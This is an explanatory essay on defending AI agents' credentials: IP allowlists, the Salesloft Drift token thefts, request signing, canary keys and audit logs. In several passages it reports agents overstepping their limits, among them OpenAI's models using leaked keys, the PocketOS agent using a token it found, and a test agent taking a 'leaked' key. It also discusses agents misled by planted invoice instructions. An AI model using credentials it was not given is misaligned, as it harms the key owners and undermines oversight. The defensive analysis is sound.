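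A setting's name doesn't always make clear what it does. In older documentation for Salesforce, a widely used online customer database, *Set Trusted IP Ranges for Your Organization* describes a list of addresses from which users can log in without an extra identity check. The list doesn't block logins from other addresses. Salesforce's *Restrict Access to Trusted IP Ranges for a Connected App* describes a list for one outside application.

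If a service checks the address only at login, a thief who copies the token issued afterwards can use it from anywhere. Salesforce's *Connected App IP Relaxation and Continuous IP Enforcement* mentions a setting that enforces login ranges on every request.

### What the second check adds

To misuse a key on a service with an allowlist, a thief needs the key and a way to call from a listed address. The chance of both is

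P(key) × P(listed address, given the key)

The list helps only to the extent that the second factor is below 1, and that depends on how the thief got the key. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 thieves find a key in a public place and that 2% of those can call from a listed address. The other 30 copy the key on the agent's own machine, whose address is listed, and can call from there. The list then reduces the average number of thieves who can use their key from 100 to 70 × 0.02 + 30 = 31.4. A stricter list could stop at most 1.4 more on average, so the firm would do better to protect the machine.

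Of the four failures, the check helps most against a copied key used elsewhere. It might have stopped the thieves who used METR's key for three weeks, if METR could have listed the addresses its staff worked from. The key leaked from a researcher's personal rented server, so such a list may not have been possible.

Checking the source address does not stop a misled agent, because its calls still come from its usual address. Limiting which outside addresses the agent may contact can help. This could prevent the billing agent from sending documents to an attacker's server, but not from paying the wrong account, because it needs to reach the accounting service.

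An allowlist also usually fails to stop an agent that exceeds its task, because the agent calls from an approved address. A partial exception is an agent that uses a credential it was not given. OpenAI's models used other people's leaked keys during training, and an allowlist on those keys would probably have refused the calls. An allowlist would have helped less at PocketOS, where the agent found the token on the machine it was working from. If the token's owner also used it from that machine, the address would have been on the list.

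The list does not stop an intruder who has access to a listed machine. The intruder can make calls from anywhere by relaying them through a small program on that machine.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The best-known test of an allowlist came in August 2025 and involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services.

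According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft found that the thieves had got into its GitHub account, where it keeps code, as early as March. They spent months there, downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's AWS systems and took the customers' tokens. When the article was published, Salesloft had not explained how they got into either the account or the AWS systems.

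The thieves used the tokens at Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. On 9 August they also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce disabled the connection on 28 August (Salesforce, 2025).

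Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had disclosed that the thefts affected them.

Cloudflare (2025) was one of them, and published a timeline of the theft. The thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next few days learning how the account was organised. On 17 August the thief logged in at 11:11:23, started copying the text of Cloudflare's support cases at 11:11:56, finished at 11:15:18, and deleted the copying job at 11:15:42 to hide it. Cloudflare later found that the stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all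 and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the copying. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, describes a similar theft from a customer of the security company Darktrace, in which everything from the login to the deletion took less than a minute, too little time for a person to order a revocation that would have stopped it.

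Zscaler, a security company, stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It left its Drift token active, planning to retire it at the end of August after making sure that nothing used it. A week after the thefts ended, Salesforce warned Zscaler that unauthorised addresses had been using the token. Zscaler revoked it immediately, but its security chief told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter by that point". The thieves had already taken customers' contact details, licence information and the text of some support cases.

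#### Okta's allowlist

Okta also used Drift, and the thieves had its token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that Salesforce refused their attempts to use it because the calls came from an address outside the range Okta had set. Okta calls this restriction the most important control in preventing the breach. Thieves later stole tokens from Gainsight, another Salesforce supplier, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (November 2025) reports that Okta again escaped harm.

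This account of Okta's defences comes from Okta itself, which sells identity products, including some that restrict access by address. The explanation is still convincing, because Okta's logs recorded the refusals and other companies with stolen Drift tokens lost data. But it is one company's experience, and these thieves were easy to stop. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that they "were not persistent" and probably ran a single script against every victim.

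The thieves might have got past Okta's list by working from inside Drift's systems at AWS, where they had found the tokens. If they could have run a program there that called Salesforce through Drift's usual connection, the calls would have come from a listed address. The list worked because they used the tokens from elsewhere.

The list also had to be narrow. Larsen and colleagues published 20 addresses that the thieves used. One belonged to AWS, one to the hosting company DigitalOcean, and 18 to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A company that refused only Tor addresses would still have let in the other two. Three of the four logins in Cloudflare's timeline came from the AWS address, so a list that admitted all of AWS, where Drift ran, would have allowed them. It would have refused the fourth, a login from DigitalOcean that the thief used for the main copying, but the thief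 could have gone back to AWS.

In the Gainsight case, a list seems to have served partly as an alarm. Krempges (2025) wrote in *Salesforce*, a set of answers for Gainsight's customers, that Salesforce had detected calls through Gainsight's connection from addresses that weren't on its list. Gainsight knew of only three affected organisations at that point, though Okta later wrote that the thieves could reach the tokens of more than 200.

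### Why few firms had one

According to Okta, an allowlist works only if the supplier states which addresses its calls will come from and the receiving service can check those addresses. Salesloft and Gainsight had stated theirs before the thefts, but Okta found that many online services have no feature for checking source addresses.

Even where both are possible, setting up these restrictions takes work. Okta's security chief described "days and weeks" of testing, investigation and discovery, with help from every supplier in the chain. The company also moved all its employees onto a private network with known exit addresses, so that it could restrict people as well as programs. A small firm with many connected products might reasonably decide that other work is more urgent.

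Salesforce has since moved much of the work of making these lists to the suppliers. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires partners whose application serves more than two customers to list the addresses from which the application will use refresh tokens. Salesforce then refuses refresh requests from any other address. This is sensible because Drift could have supplied one list for hundreds of customers instead of leaving each to make its own. The lists were due on 11 May 2026, but Docusign (2026) was still introducing them in August.

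The requirement has two limits. Salesforce checks the address when a program exchanges a refresh token, so the check wouldn't by itself stop a thief who uses a stolen access token before it expires. The requirement also works only if the supplier is honest. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes attackers who phoned employees, posed as IT support, and persuaded them to authorise an application the attackers controlled. Attackers who supply the list for their own application will put their own addresses on it, so the customer would need a separate list.

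Attackers have continued to steal tokens from suppliers. In June 2026, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, an attacker broke into the market-research company Klue and stole the tokens that connected Klue to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, Slack and other services.

### Agents that run on someone else's network

An allowlist works best when an agent has its own address, but many agents run on the systems of the company that makes the model. Their calls come from that company's egress range, the block of addresses it uses for outgoing calls, and so do its other customers' calls.

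OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists one set of addresses for ChatGPT's connections to other services and another for OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that an allowlist identifies traffic from its network, "not a specific user or workspace". Anthropic likewise tells customers that its services share an address range, that it offers no dedicated addresses to individual organisations, and that allowlisting the range admits traffic from its infrastructure as a whole.

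On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *IP addresses* gave two IPv4 ranges for outgoing calls:

160.79.104.0/21 has 2^(32 − 21) = 2,048 addresses

153.61.208.0/20 has 2^(32 − 20) = 4,096 addresses

The ranges don't overlap, so together they contain 6,144 addresses, or about one in 700,000 of all IPv4 addresses. The list may be less strict than that small share suggests, because Anthropic uses these addresses when its models call outside tools. A thief might only need an Anthropic account and a way to make its agent send the stolen key. The list would still stop a thief who doesn't know where the key normally works, or who runs one script against hundreds of victims.

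A range of 6,144 addresses may not fit on the list. Salesforce allows only 256 addresses in an application's refresh-token list. Salesforce's *Create an External Client App* warns that some programs that connect through MCP use more addresses than its lists can hold, and advises checking with the supplier first.

It's also easy to copy the wrong ranges. Anthropic publishes separate ranges for the calls it receives. One of them, 160.79.104.0/23, is the first quarter of the outgoing /21, and the other lies outside both outgoing ranges. A firm that copied the incoming list would admit only 512 of the 6,144 outgoing addresses, or one in twelve. The agent might then work occasionally, which is harder to diagnose than complete failure.

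When the billing agent runs on a shared network, the service still needs a credential that identifies the firm and the agent. OpenAI recommends mutual TLS to prove that a call comes from ChatGPT, and OAuth to establish which user it is for. The TLS certificate is better evidence than an address that the call comes from ChatGPT, but neither identifies the customer, so the service needs OAuth in both cases.

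The firm can narrow the range of addresses by running the agent's program itself or by sending the agent's calls through a proxy with a fixed address. QuotaGuard sells such a proxy service from $19 a month and gives each customer two fixed addresses. A firm should ask whether other customers share those addresses.

The firm should also be careful where it keeps the proxy login. QuotaGuard's instructions put the username and password in an environment variable on the agent's machine. If the accounting service's key is stored the same way, a thief who copies all the variables gets both the key and access to a listed address. It would be safer for the firm to run its own proxy that holds the key and accepts calls only from the agent's machine.

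### Addresses that change or belong to many machines

Cloud platforms often give a program a different outgoing address from one day to the next. In an office, by contrast, a router usually gives all the machines behind it one public address, a technique called network address translation (NAT). If the firm's three agents run in its office, the accounting service sees the same address for all of them, so separate lists for their keys would be identical. Calls from an infected laptop on the same network would also come from the listed address. Some mobile and home internet providers put many unrelated customers behind one address, so an agent on a home connection may share its listed address with strangers.

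Lists go out of date when a supplier changes its systems. Xappex's *Resolving Salesforce Login Issues Caused by IP Restrictions* explains one set of lockouts. To meet Salesforce's new security rules, Xappex, which makes software for working with Salesforce data, began sending logins through its own servers instead of directly from the user's computer. Salesforce then refused those logins for customers who hadn't added the servers to their lists.

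A partly outdated list can be more confusing because only some calls fail. *List of IP Addresses to Be Allowlisted*, a notice from the data-transfer service dataloader.io, gives 13 addresses, three of which customers had to add by 11 January 2026. If the service used all 13 equally, a customer who missed the notice would refuse 3 of every 13 calls, or 23%. QuotaGuard has two addresses, and if a customer forgets one, refreshes fail in a way that looks random in the logs.

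To change an agent's address safely, the firm follows the same order as for replacing a key. It adds the new address, confirms that calls from it succeed, moves the agent, and then removes the old address. QuotaGuard's *How to Update Your Salesforce IP Allowlist Without Breaking Customer Authentication* warns that a supplier who does this in the wrong order locks out every customer at once, because Salesforce gives no grace period. Removing the old address is easy to forget because nothing breaks if it stays on the list. Anthropic lists five retired addresses that customers should remove. If somebody else later gets one of them, a list that still includes it would allow their calls.

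OpenAI advises customers to fetch its IP address ranges regularly and update their allowlists automatically. This prevents most stale entries, but the updating program should reject a file that is empty or much larger than the last one. Otherwise a supplier's mistake could lock out every agent or allow calls from many unrelated addresses.

If the administrator's credential for cancelling the billing agent's payments works only from the office, an internet failure there could also prevent the administrator from cancelling the 10:30 payments. Listing a second address, on a separate connection, would avoid this.

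### Signatures in place of addresses

DPoP and mutual TLS tie a credential to a private key instead of a network address, so the agent can move without anyone having to change a list, and a stranger on the same network can't use the credential without the key. According to CyberScoop, Okta's security chief thinks DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift thefts. Okta sells support for DPoP, and the claim holds only if Drift would have kept its private keys where the thieves couldn't copy them.

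Web Bot Auth is a third option, intended for agents that visit services they have no prior arrangement with. Its main specification is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a September 2026 draft for the IETF by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. They consider address lists a poor way to recognise an agent. When an agent's operator rents addresses from a cloud company, both publish them, and little connects the addresses to the operator. Buying a dedicated block is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

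For the billing agent, the alternative would work like this:

1. The firm creates a key pair for the agent and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's program signs each request with the private key. It includes that web address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The accounting service fetches the public key from the web address, unless it already has a recent copy, and verifies the signature.
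4. The service applies its own rules for callers with that web address, such as a limit on the number of calls.

The firm can replace the key without changing the web address, so services still recognise the agent. The signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major say the signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone has authorised the request.

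Request signing also doesn't protect a stolen token by default. A thief could present the billing agent's token and sign the request with a key published at the thief's own web address, and the signature would be valid. To stop this, the accounting service has to record which web address may use each token, as it would with network addresses. If a model provider signs for all its customers with one key, the signature identifies the provider and not the firm, as with a shared egress range. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that an operator wants services to tell apart.

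The required signature can cover just the name of the service and the agent's web address. If it covers nothing else, someone who captures one request can reuse the signature for a different action at the same service until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A DPoP proof is stricter because it always covers the type of request and the address within the service. The billing agent can sign those details too. It can also sign a hash of the request's contents, so that the signature covers the amount and the payee, which DPoP proofs leave out.

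Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. After a theft, the firm removes the public key from its web address, but services keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. The draft's sample reply lets a service keep its copy for 86,400 seconds, or one day.

| Check | What a thief with only a copied token lacks | What happens if the agent moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address list | A listed address | Calls fail until someone updates the list | Every machine at a listed address passes |
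| Mutual TLS | The agent's private key | Nothing | A load balancer may hide the certificate from the gateway |
| DPoP | The agent's private key | Nothing | Issuer and service must both support it |
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's signing key, if the service links it to the token | Nothing | No revocation, and weak protection against reuse unless the agent signs more than it has to |

A key-bound token is better than an address list if a firm can choose, but the two work well together. If a thief copies a private key from a file or steals DPoP proofs signed in advance, the list can still block calls from another machine. Many services accept only an API key, and an address list may be the only second check they offer. The list is worth using there if the agent has a fixed address that few other machines share.

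## What records of allowed and refused calls can prove

Okta learned from refused calls in its logs that thieves had tried to use its stolen Drift token. Any check a gateway makes can leave similar evidence. Grant records log credentials issued and calls allowed, while refusal records log credentials denied and calls refused. Both help a firm work out what happened, but it's easy to read too much into either.

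### What each entry should contain

| Field | What an investigator can do with it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Put events in order and measure the revocation window | The clocks of the issuer and the gateway disagree |
| Agent identity | Connect the call to one agent and its owner | The gateway works it out from the credential, so a borrowed key puts the wrong agent's name in the log |
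| Credential identifier | Distinguish the old key from the new one | Someone logs the key itself, and the log becomes a place to steal keys |
| User acted for | Trace the call to a person | The agent serves several people and nobody records which |
| Source address | Compare the call with the agent's usual address | The gateway logs the address of its own load balancer |
| Action | See what the caller asked for | The entry has "pay" but no amount or payee |
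| Decision | Separate attempts from accepted calls | The gateway logs only refusals, or only successes |
| Reason for refusal | Separate an expired token from a stolen key | The entry names only the first check that failed |

The credential identifier, source address and reason for refusal go beyond the minimum that Kasselman and colleagues set. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds another gap in the version that Kasselman's working group adopted, which requires records to include the action but not details such as the recipient. Those details are most of what matters for the billing agent.

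The identifier can be a short label that the issuer assigns to each key, such as B1. Anyone who reads the log can then tell which key a caller used without being able to use that key.

The reason for a refusal may be in a different log. A gateway that checks tokens with the issuer may be able to record only that a token was "inactive". An investigator then has to look up the token's identifier in the issuer's records to find out whether it had expired or the firm had revoked it.

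*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that a system should create each record when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it after the job is finished. An agent stopped halfway through a job may never write records left until the end.

Many firms don't seem to have records this good. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three causes: shared credentials, agents that serve several people without a record of who asked for each task, and identity systems that don't link an agent to anyone accountable. It describes all three as gaps that mature standards can already close.

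### Ten entries from one day

Suppose one gateway handles all three agents' calls and checks source addresses only for payments. The billing agent runs at 203.0.113.10, the research agent at 203.0.113.20 and the deployment agent at 203.0.113.30. The billing key, B1, leaks at 10:00. Entries 5 and 8 come from the issuer's log, and the rest from the gateway's.

| | Time | Agent and key | User | Source address | Action | Decision |
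|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58:02 | Billing, B1 | Priya | 203.0.113.10 | Read invoice 4471 | Allowed |
| 2 | 10:12:40 | Billing, B1 | None | 198.51.100.7 | Download all invoices | Allowed |
| 3 | 10:13:05 | Billing, B1 | None | 198.51.100.7 | Pay £8,000 to account ending 302 | Refused: address not listed |
| 4 | 10:31:17 | Deployment, D1 | None | 203.0.113.20 | Read server settings | Allowed |
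| 5 | 11:00:00 | Billing, B1 | Administrator | Office | Revoke key | Done |
| 6 | 11:04:00 | Billing, B1 | None | 198.51.100.7 | Download supplier list | Allowed |
| 7 | 11:04:20 | Billing, B1 | None | 198.51.100.7 | Download all invoices | Refused: key revoked |
| 8 | 11:10:00 | Billing, B2 | Administrator | Office | Issue key | Done |
| 9 | 11:12:31 | Billing, B2 | Priya | 203.0.113.10 | Read invoice 4472 | Allowed |
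| 10 | 14:20:09 | Billing, B1 | None | 203.0.113.10 | Read invoice 4480 | Refused: key revoked |

Entries 2 and 6 show that someone with key B1 asked for every invoice and the supplier list, and that the gateway allowed both requests. The firm should assume that the caller has this data and decide whom to tell. The caller was probably a thief, because the address isn't one of the firm's and the calls name no user. The log doesn't show when the key leaked, only that someone else had it by 10:12:40.

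A record of an allowed call doesn't prove that the call took effect, though. The accounting service may have failed after the gateway passed the request on, or it may have queued a payment that goes out later. In their live-agent test of unfinished revocations, Liu and colleagues counted changes in the files and databases instead of relying on the gateways' replies. The firm can similarly check the accounting service's download records and the bank statement.

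Entry 3 shows a refused attempt to pay £8,000. The thief didn't get the money through this call, but the entry includes part of the number of an account the thief wanted to pay, which is the most useful lead in the log. The firm can search for other payments to that account and give the partial number to the bank.

Entries 5 and 6 give a revocation window of four minutes, if the two clocks agree. Entry 7 shows that the gateway had started refusing B1 and that the thief still had it.

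A run of refusals after a revocation can also be misleading. If the gateway had lost contact with the issuer and failed closed, it would have refused everyone, including the thief. Entry 9 rules that out because the billing agent's new key worked. Liu and colleagues make the same point about experiments, where counting only refused calls can hide that legitimate callers also lost access.

Entry 10 also shows that someone or something still has B1, but this call came from the billing agent's own machine. The caller is most likely a second copy of the agent that nobody moved to the new key, though it could be an intruder on that machine. The firm should look for the forgotten copy first and, if it doesn't find one, take the possibility of an intruder seriously.

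### Which agent, and why

Entry 4 is the hardest to interpret. The key, D1, belongs to the deployment agent, but the call came from the research agent's machine. The research agent may have found D1 in a shared folder and used it, as the agent at PocketOS used a key that it found. An intruder on that machine or an employee running a test could have done the same. Or someone may have moved the deployment agent to that machine without updating the records. The entry would be identical in all four cases. If the log had recorded the key but not the source address, a reader would have attributed the call to the deployment agent and seen no sign of anything odd.

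If D1 were bound to a private key in the deployment machine's hardware, the firm could rule out most of these explanations. According to Surapani and colleagues, a signature can reliably show that the holder of a private key signed a message, but not that a person understood and intended the action that followed, because a language model's reasoning comes between the person's request and the call. They consider proof of understanding and intent an open problem that more cryptography can't solve.

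The gap is widest when a planted instruction has misled the agent. If small print in an invoice gets the billing agent to pay the wrong account, the log shows the right agent, key, user and address, and a payment that looks like the others. An investigator would also need the agent's own history of what Priya asked, which documents it read and which calls followed.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, describes how an investigator can often trace an action back to a request through the sequence of user messages, model output and tool calls. The investigator can then classify the action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The study treats this classification as interpretation, not recovery of evidence. That caution is right because the reasons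 a model writes for a call may not be what led to it.

A service attacked by an outside agent can learn even less from its logs. They show accounts, addresses and actions, but not which company's model was behind them or which of that company's customers was running it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced the attack. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in that evaluation while running it, and the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

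### All deleted keys under one name

A record of a refused call is much less useful if it doesn't show which key the caller used. Leon found an example while measuring how long deleted Google keys keep working. Google's console graphs traffic by credential, but it labelled the refused calls "apikey:UNKNOWN". Refused calls made with a key deleted days earlier went into the same group.

Leon guesses that Google still links deleted keys to their project because customers can restore them. But the label "apikey:UNKNOWN" doesn't identify the key, so a rise in calls with that label could mean that a thief is still trying the leaked key, or that a legitimate program is still using a different deleted key.

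Such a graph would group entries 7 and 10 with refused calls under any other key the firm had deleted, so the firm couldn't tell that somebody was still trying B1. Leon suggests looking for accepted calls during the time a deleted key may still work, since the graph does list those under the right key.

An issuer can easily fix this by keeping a deleted key's identifier and hash after the key stops working, so that gateways can label the refusals correctly. If the issuer doesn't do this, a firm can get a similar result by disabling a key for a while before deleting it, provided the console still names disabled keys.

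### A thousand refusals and three attacks

Most refusals are harmless. Tokens expire in the middle of a job, suppliers change their addresses, and a badly written program may repeat a failed call hundreds of times. Suppose the firm's gateways log 1,000 refusals in a month, and 3 of them come from attacks. The chance that a refusal picked at random is an attack is

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

Spending five minutes on each of the month's refusals would take over 83 hours, nearly all of it wasted, so in practice people would stop checking them.

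Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 refusals combine a revoked key with an address that isn't on the list, and that these 10 include all 3 attacks. The chance that one of them is an attack is

3 / 10 = 30%

The combination of an invalid key and an unlisted address is useful because it's rare among harmless refusals. It appears in all 3 attacks but in only 7 of the 997 other refusals, or 0.7%. Checking all 10 takes 50 minutes. A forgotten copy of an agent usually calls from a listed address, and an agent that has moved usually has a valid key. The 7 might come from a copy on an employee's laptop at home.

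The gateway can't always detect this combination by itself. If it stops at the first failed check, it records "key revoked" as the only reason in entry 7 and never compares the address with the allowlist. The firm can make that comparison later if the entry includes the address and the firm has kept the version of the allowlist that applied at the time.

The numbers are invented, and the example optimistically assumes that the 10 include every attack. A thief with a working key may cause no refusals. Entry 2, the largest theft in the firm's log, was an allowed call. The firm therefore needs to search allowed calls similarly, looking for signs such as a key's first use from a new address.

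The 30% also depends on how common attacks are. If a month had no attacks and the same 7 harmless coincidences, every alert would be false. That is tolerable when a person responds to an alert by checking a log, but less so when the alert automatically cuts off an agent.

### Alerts that cut off one client

A firm can create a much clearer signal by planting a canary credential, a fake key with no legitimate use, so anyone who tries it has been looking where they shouldn't. In *Optional Traps* (November 2026), the independent researcher Ghifiardi tested whether this works when the intruder is an AI agent, and whether the alert can safely trigger a revocation.

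The main experiment used an imitation records service whose debugging page leaked a working key. A small language model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, had the task of exporting the records. It ran 20 times in each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
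| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page gives out a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the third set-up, any use of the canary key made the gateway refuse that client for 15 minutes, even if the client also had a valid key. In the one session without a revocation, the model read the page but then sent a credential that the gateway didn't recognise, which didn't trigger the block.

Removing the leak accounted for all the prevention. The canary added no measurable prevention, but it identified which client had tried to steal the records. Because the sample is small, 0 successes out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 16.1%. Ghifiardi had also told the model where the relevant pages were, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would find the bait.

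An earlier trial suggests that a decoy's placement matters. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy placed beside a real leak, took the real key and exported the records in six calls. The trial ran only one session for each type of decoy, but it makes sense that an agent with a working key wouldn't look for another.

To test how quickly the system responded, Ghifiardi ran it on Google Cloud and gave the attacking client a valid token. The token worked until the client logged in to a decoy server, which raised an alert. The gateway refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while a separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. Each time comes from a single run, and the revocation had to reach only one gateway, so these results give little idea of the delay at an issuer with thousands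 of servers.

The last experiments put several attacking agents and one legitimate agent on the same system. In one of them, the gateway cut off three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the bait, and left the others alone. In another, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page and used the "leaked" key instead, so the gateway cut it off too.

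This undermines the usual argument for canaries, that only intruders touch them. OpenAI's models and the agent at PocketOS also used keys they had come across. A firm would want to know if its agent did this, but such use isn't evidence of a break-in. A 15-minute block is a reasonable automatic response because it stops a thief quickly and does little harm if the alarm is false, but a person should decide whether to revoke the key permanently.

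The block also has to apply to the right client. Ghifiardi's gateway identified clients by network address in most of the tests, and the paper warns that blocking an address could also block other clients behind it. If three agents in one office shared an address, a single alert could stop all three. Blocking the agent's authenticated identity instead would avoid that. The gateway must also reject forged alerts, as Ghifiardi's did, or an attacker could use them to block legitimate agents.

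### Who writes the log

Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. For actions, the safest approach is to have the gateway, rather than the agent, write each entry and send it to storage that the agent's credentials can't change. An intruder who controls the agent's program can make it write false entries or none.

*Hearsay* (2026) applies this to the program around the model, which often produces the only account of what an agent did. A separate process records every request the program sends to the model and every reply. A script then checks each account against the other to find what the program omitted, invented or rewrote. The comparison has to be mechanical because giving people the second record didn't improve their answers. They mostly cited the agent's own words, which prove that the agent produced them but not that they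 are true.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' calls on a separate machine, each entry has a number *i* and a hash

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contents of entry *i*)

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Suppose an intruder edits entry 3 of the firm's log to hide the account number. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches its contents. If the intruder recalculates it, entry 4 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old one.

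But an intruder who can write to the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 3 onwards, and the altered log will pass a hash check. Only someone who kept an earlier copy of the latest hash can detect the change. If the firm sent that hash to its auditor every hour, an intruder could rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed. Ghifiardi's logs had no such protection, and the paper acknowledges that anyone able to replace all the evidence could recompute the chain.

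Another option is to calculate the hashes with a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on logs of ten entries. The researchers edited, deleted, reordered and forged entries in five ways, 100 times each, and the checking program detected all 500 attempts. The mathematics guarantees most of this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. None of the five methods removed entries from the end of the log. Doing so would leave a shorter chain that is still valid, but an outside copy of the latest hash also guards against that.

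### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can't reveal a call that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

Numbering log entries can reveal that one has been removed. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, uses independent recorders to watch the points that an agent's actions have to pass through, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers what it observes on each channel, so if entry 57 disappears, the jump from 56 to 58 shows that something is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal a call that avoids the recorder, because that call never gets a number.

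The firm needs a second record, kept by someone else, to find those calls. It can compare its payment log with the bank statement. If a payment is on the statement but not in the log, it either bypassed the gateway or its log entry was lost. If a payment is in the log but not on the statement, it may have failed or may still be in a queue.

Missing entries matter most when a firm claims that something always or never happens. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first narrows this to a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 needed prior approval, recorded by the authorisation server, for that recipient and that file. The auditor compares the agent's log with the server's approval log and the mail gateway's delivery log.

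For one email, all three records match. A second email has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the server's complete log contains no approval for it, which contradicts the firm's claim that a person approved every email. For a third, the agent's log lacks a reference number and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage move, so nobody can determine whether a person approved it. Even without the second email, the third would prevent the firm from proving its claim.

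One matching payment would also disprove the statement that "the thief paid nobody with B1". To support it, the firm would need both a log showing no such payment and a complete list of payments from the bank.

### Privacy and the EU's retention rules

The more a log records, the more harm a leak can do. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete record can contain the user's whole task, personal data that the agent retrieved, and details from its tokens. A firm can reduce the risk by leaving out document text, encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who can read the log, but it still has to keep enough detail to identify a wrong payment.

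Deleting old entries would break a hash chain. The aiAuthZ system calculates the hashes from digests of the contents, so it can erase the encrypted contents after a set period and leave the rest of each entry in place. The firm can still verify the chain and show what each decision was. The part that remains may still include personal data, such as Priya's name. Someone could also work out short contents from their digest, for example by testing all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers against a plain hash.

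The law will require logs for some agents in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping article of the AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, and those fields don't include a credential identifier or a reason for refusal.

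Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Article 19 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change either period, and financial institutions follow their own sector's record-keeping rules.

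These duties don't apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date some websites still show. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as some in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

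An agent that screens job applicants may well be high-risk, but one that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't. Surapani and colleagues point out that even a system used in a listed field can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. They also stress that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but doesn't prescribe a design. More detailed standards are being developed. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was open for comment.

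Six months is a reasonable minimum for other firms too, but it may be too short for slow intrusions. The thieves in the Drift case entered Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March 2025, and customers learned of the thefts in late August. By then, a firm that kept logs for only six months would have been within weeks of deleting those from the first days of the break-in.
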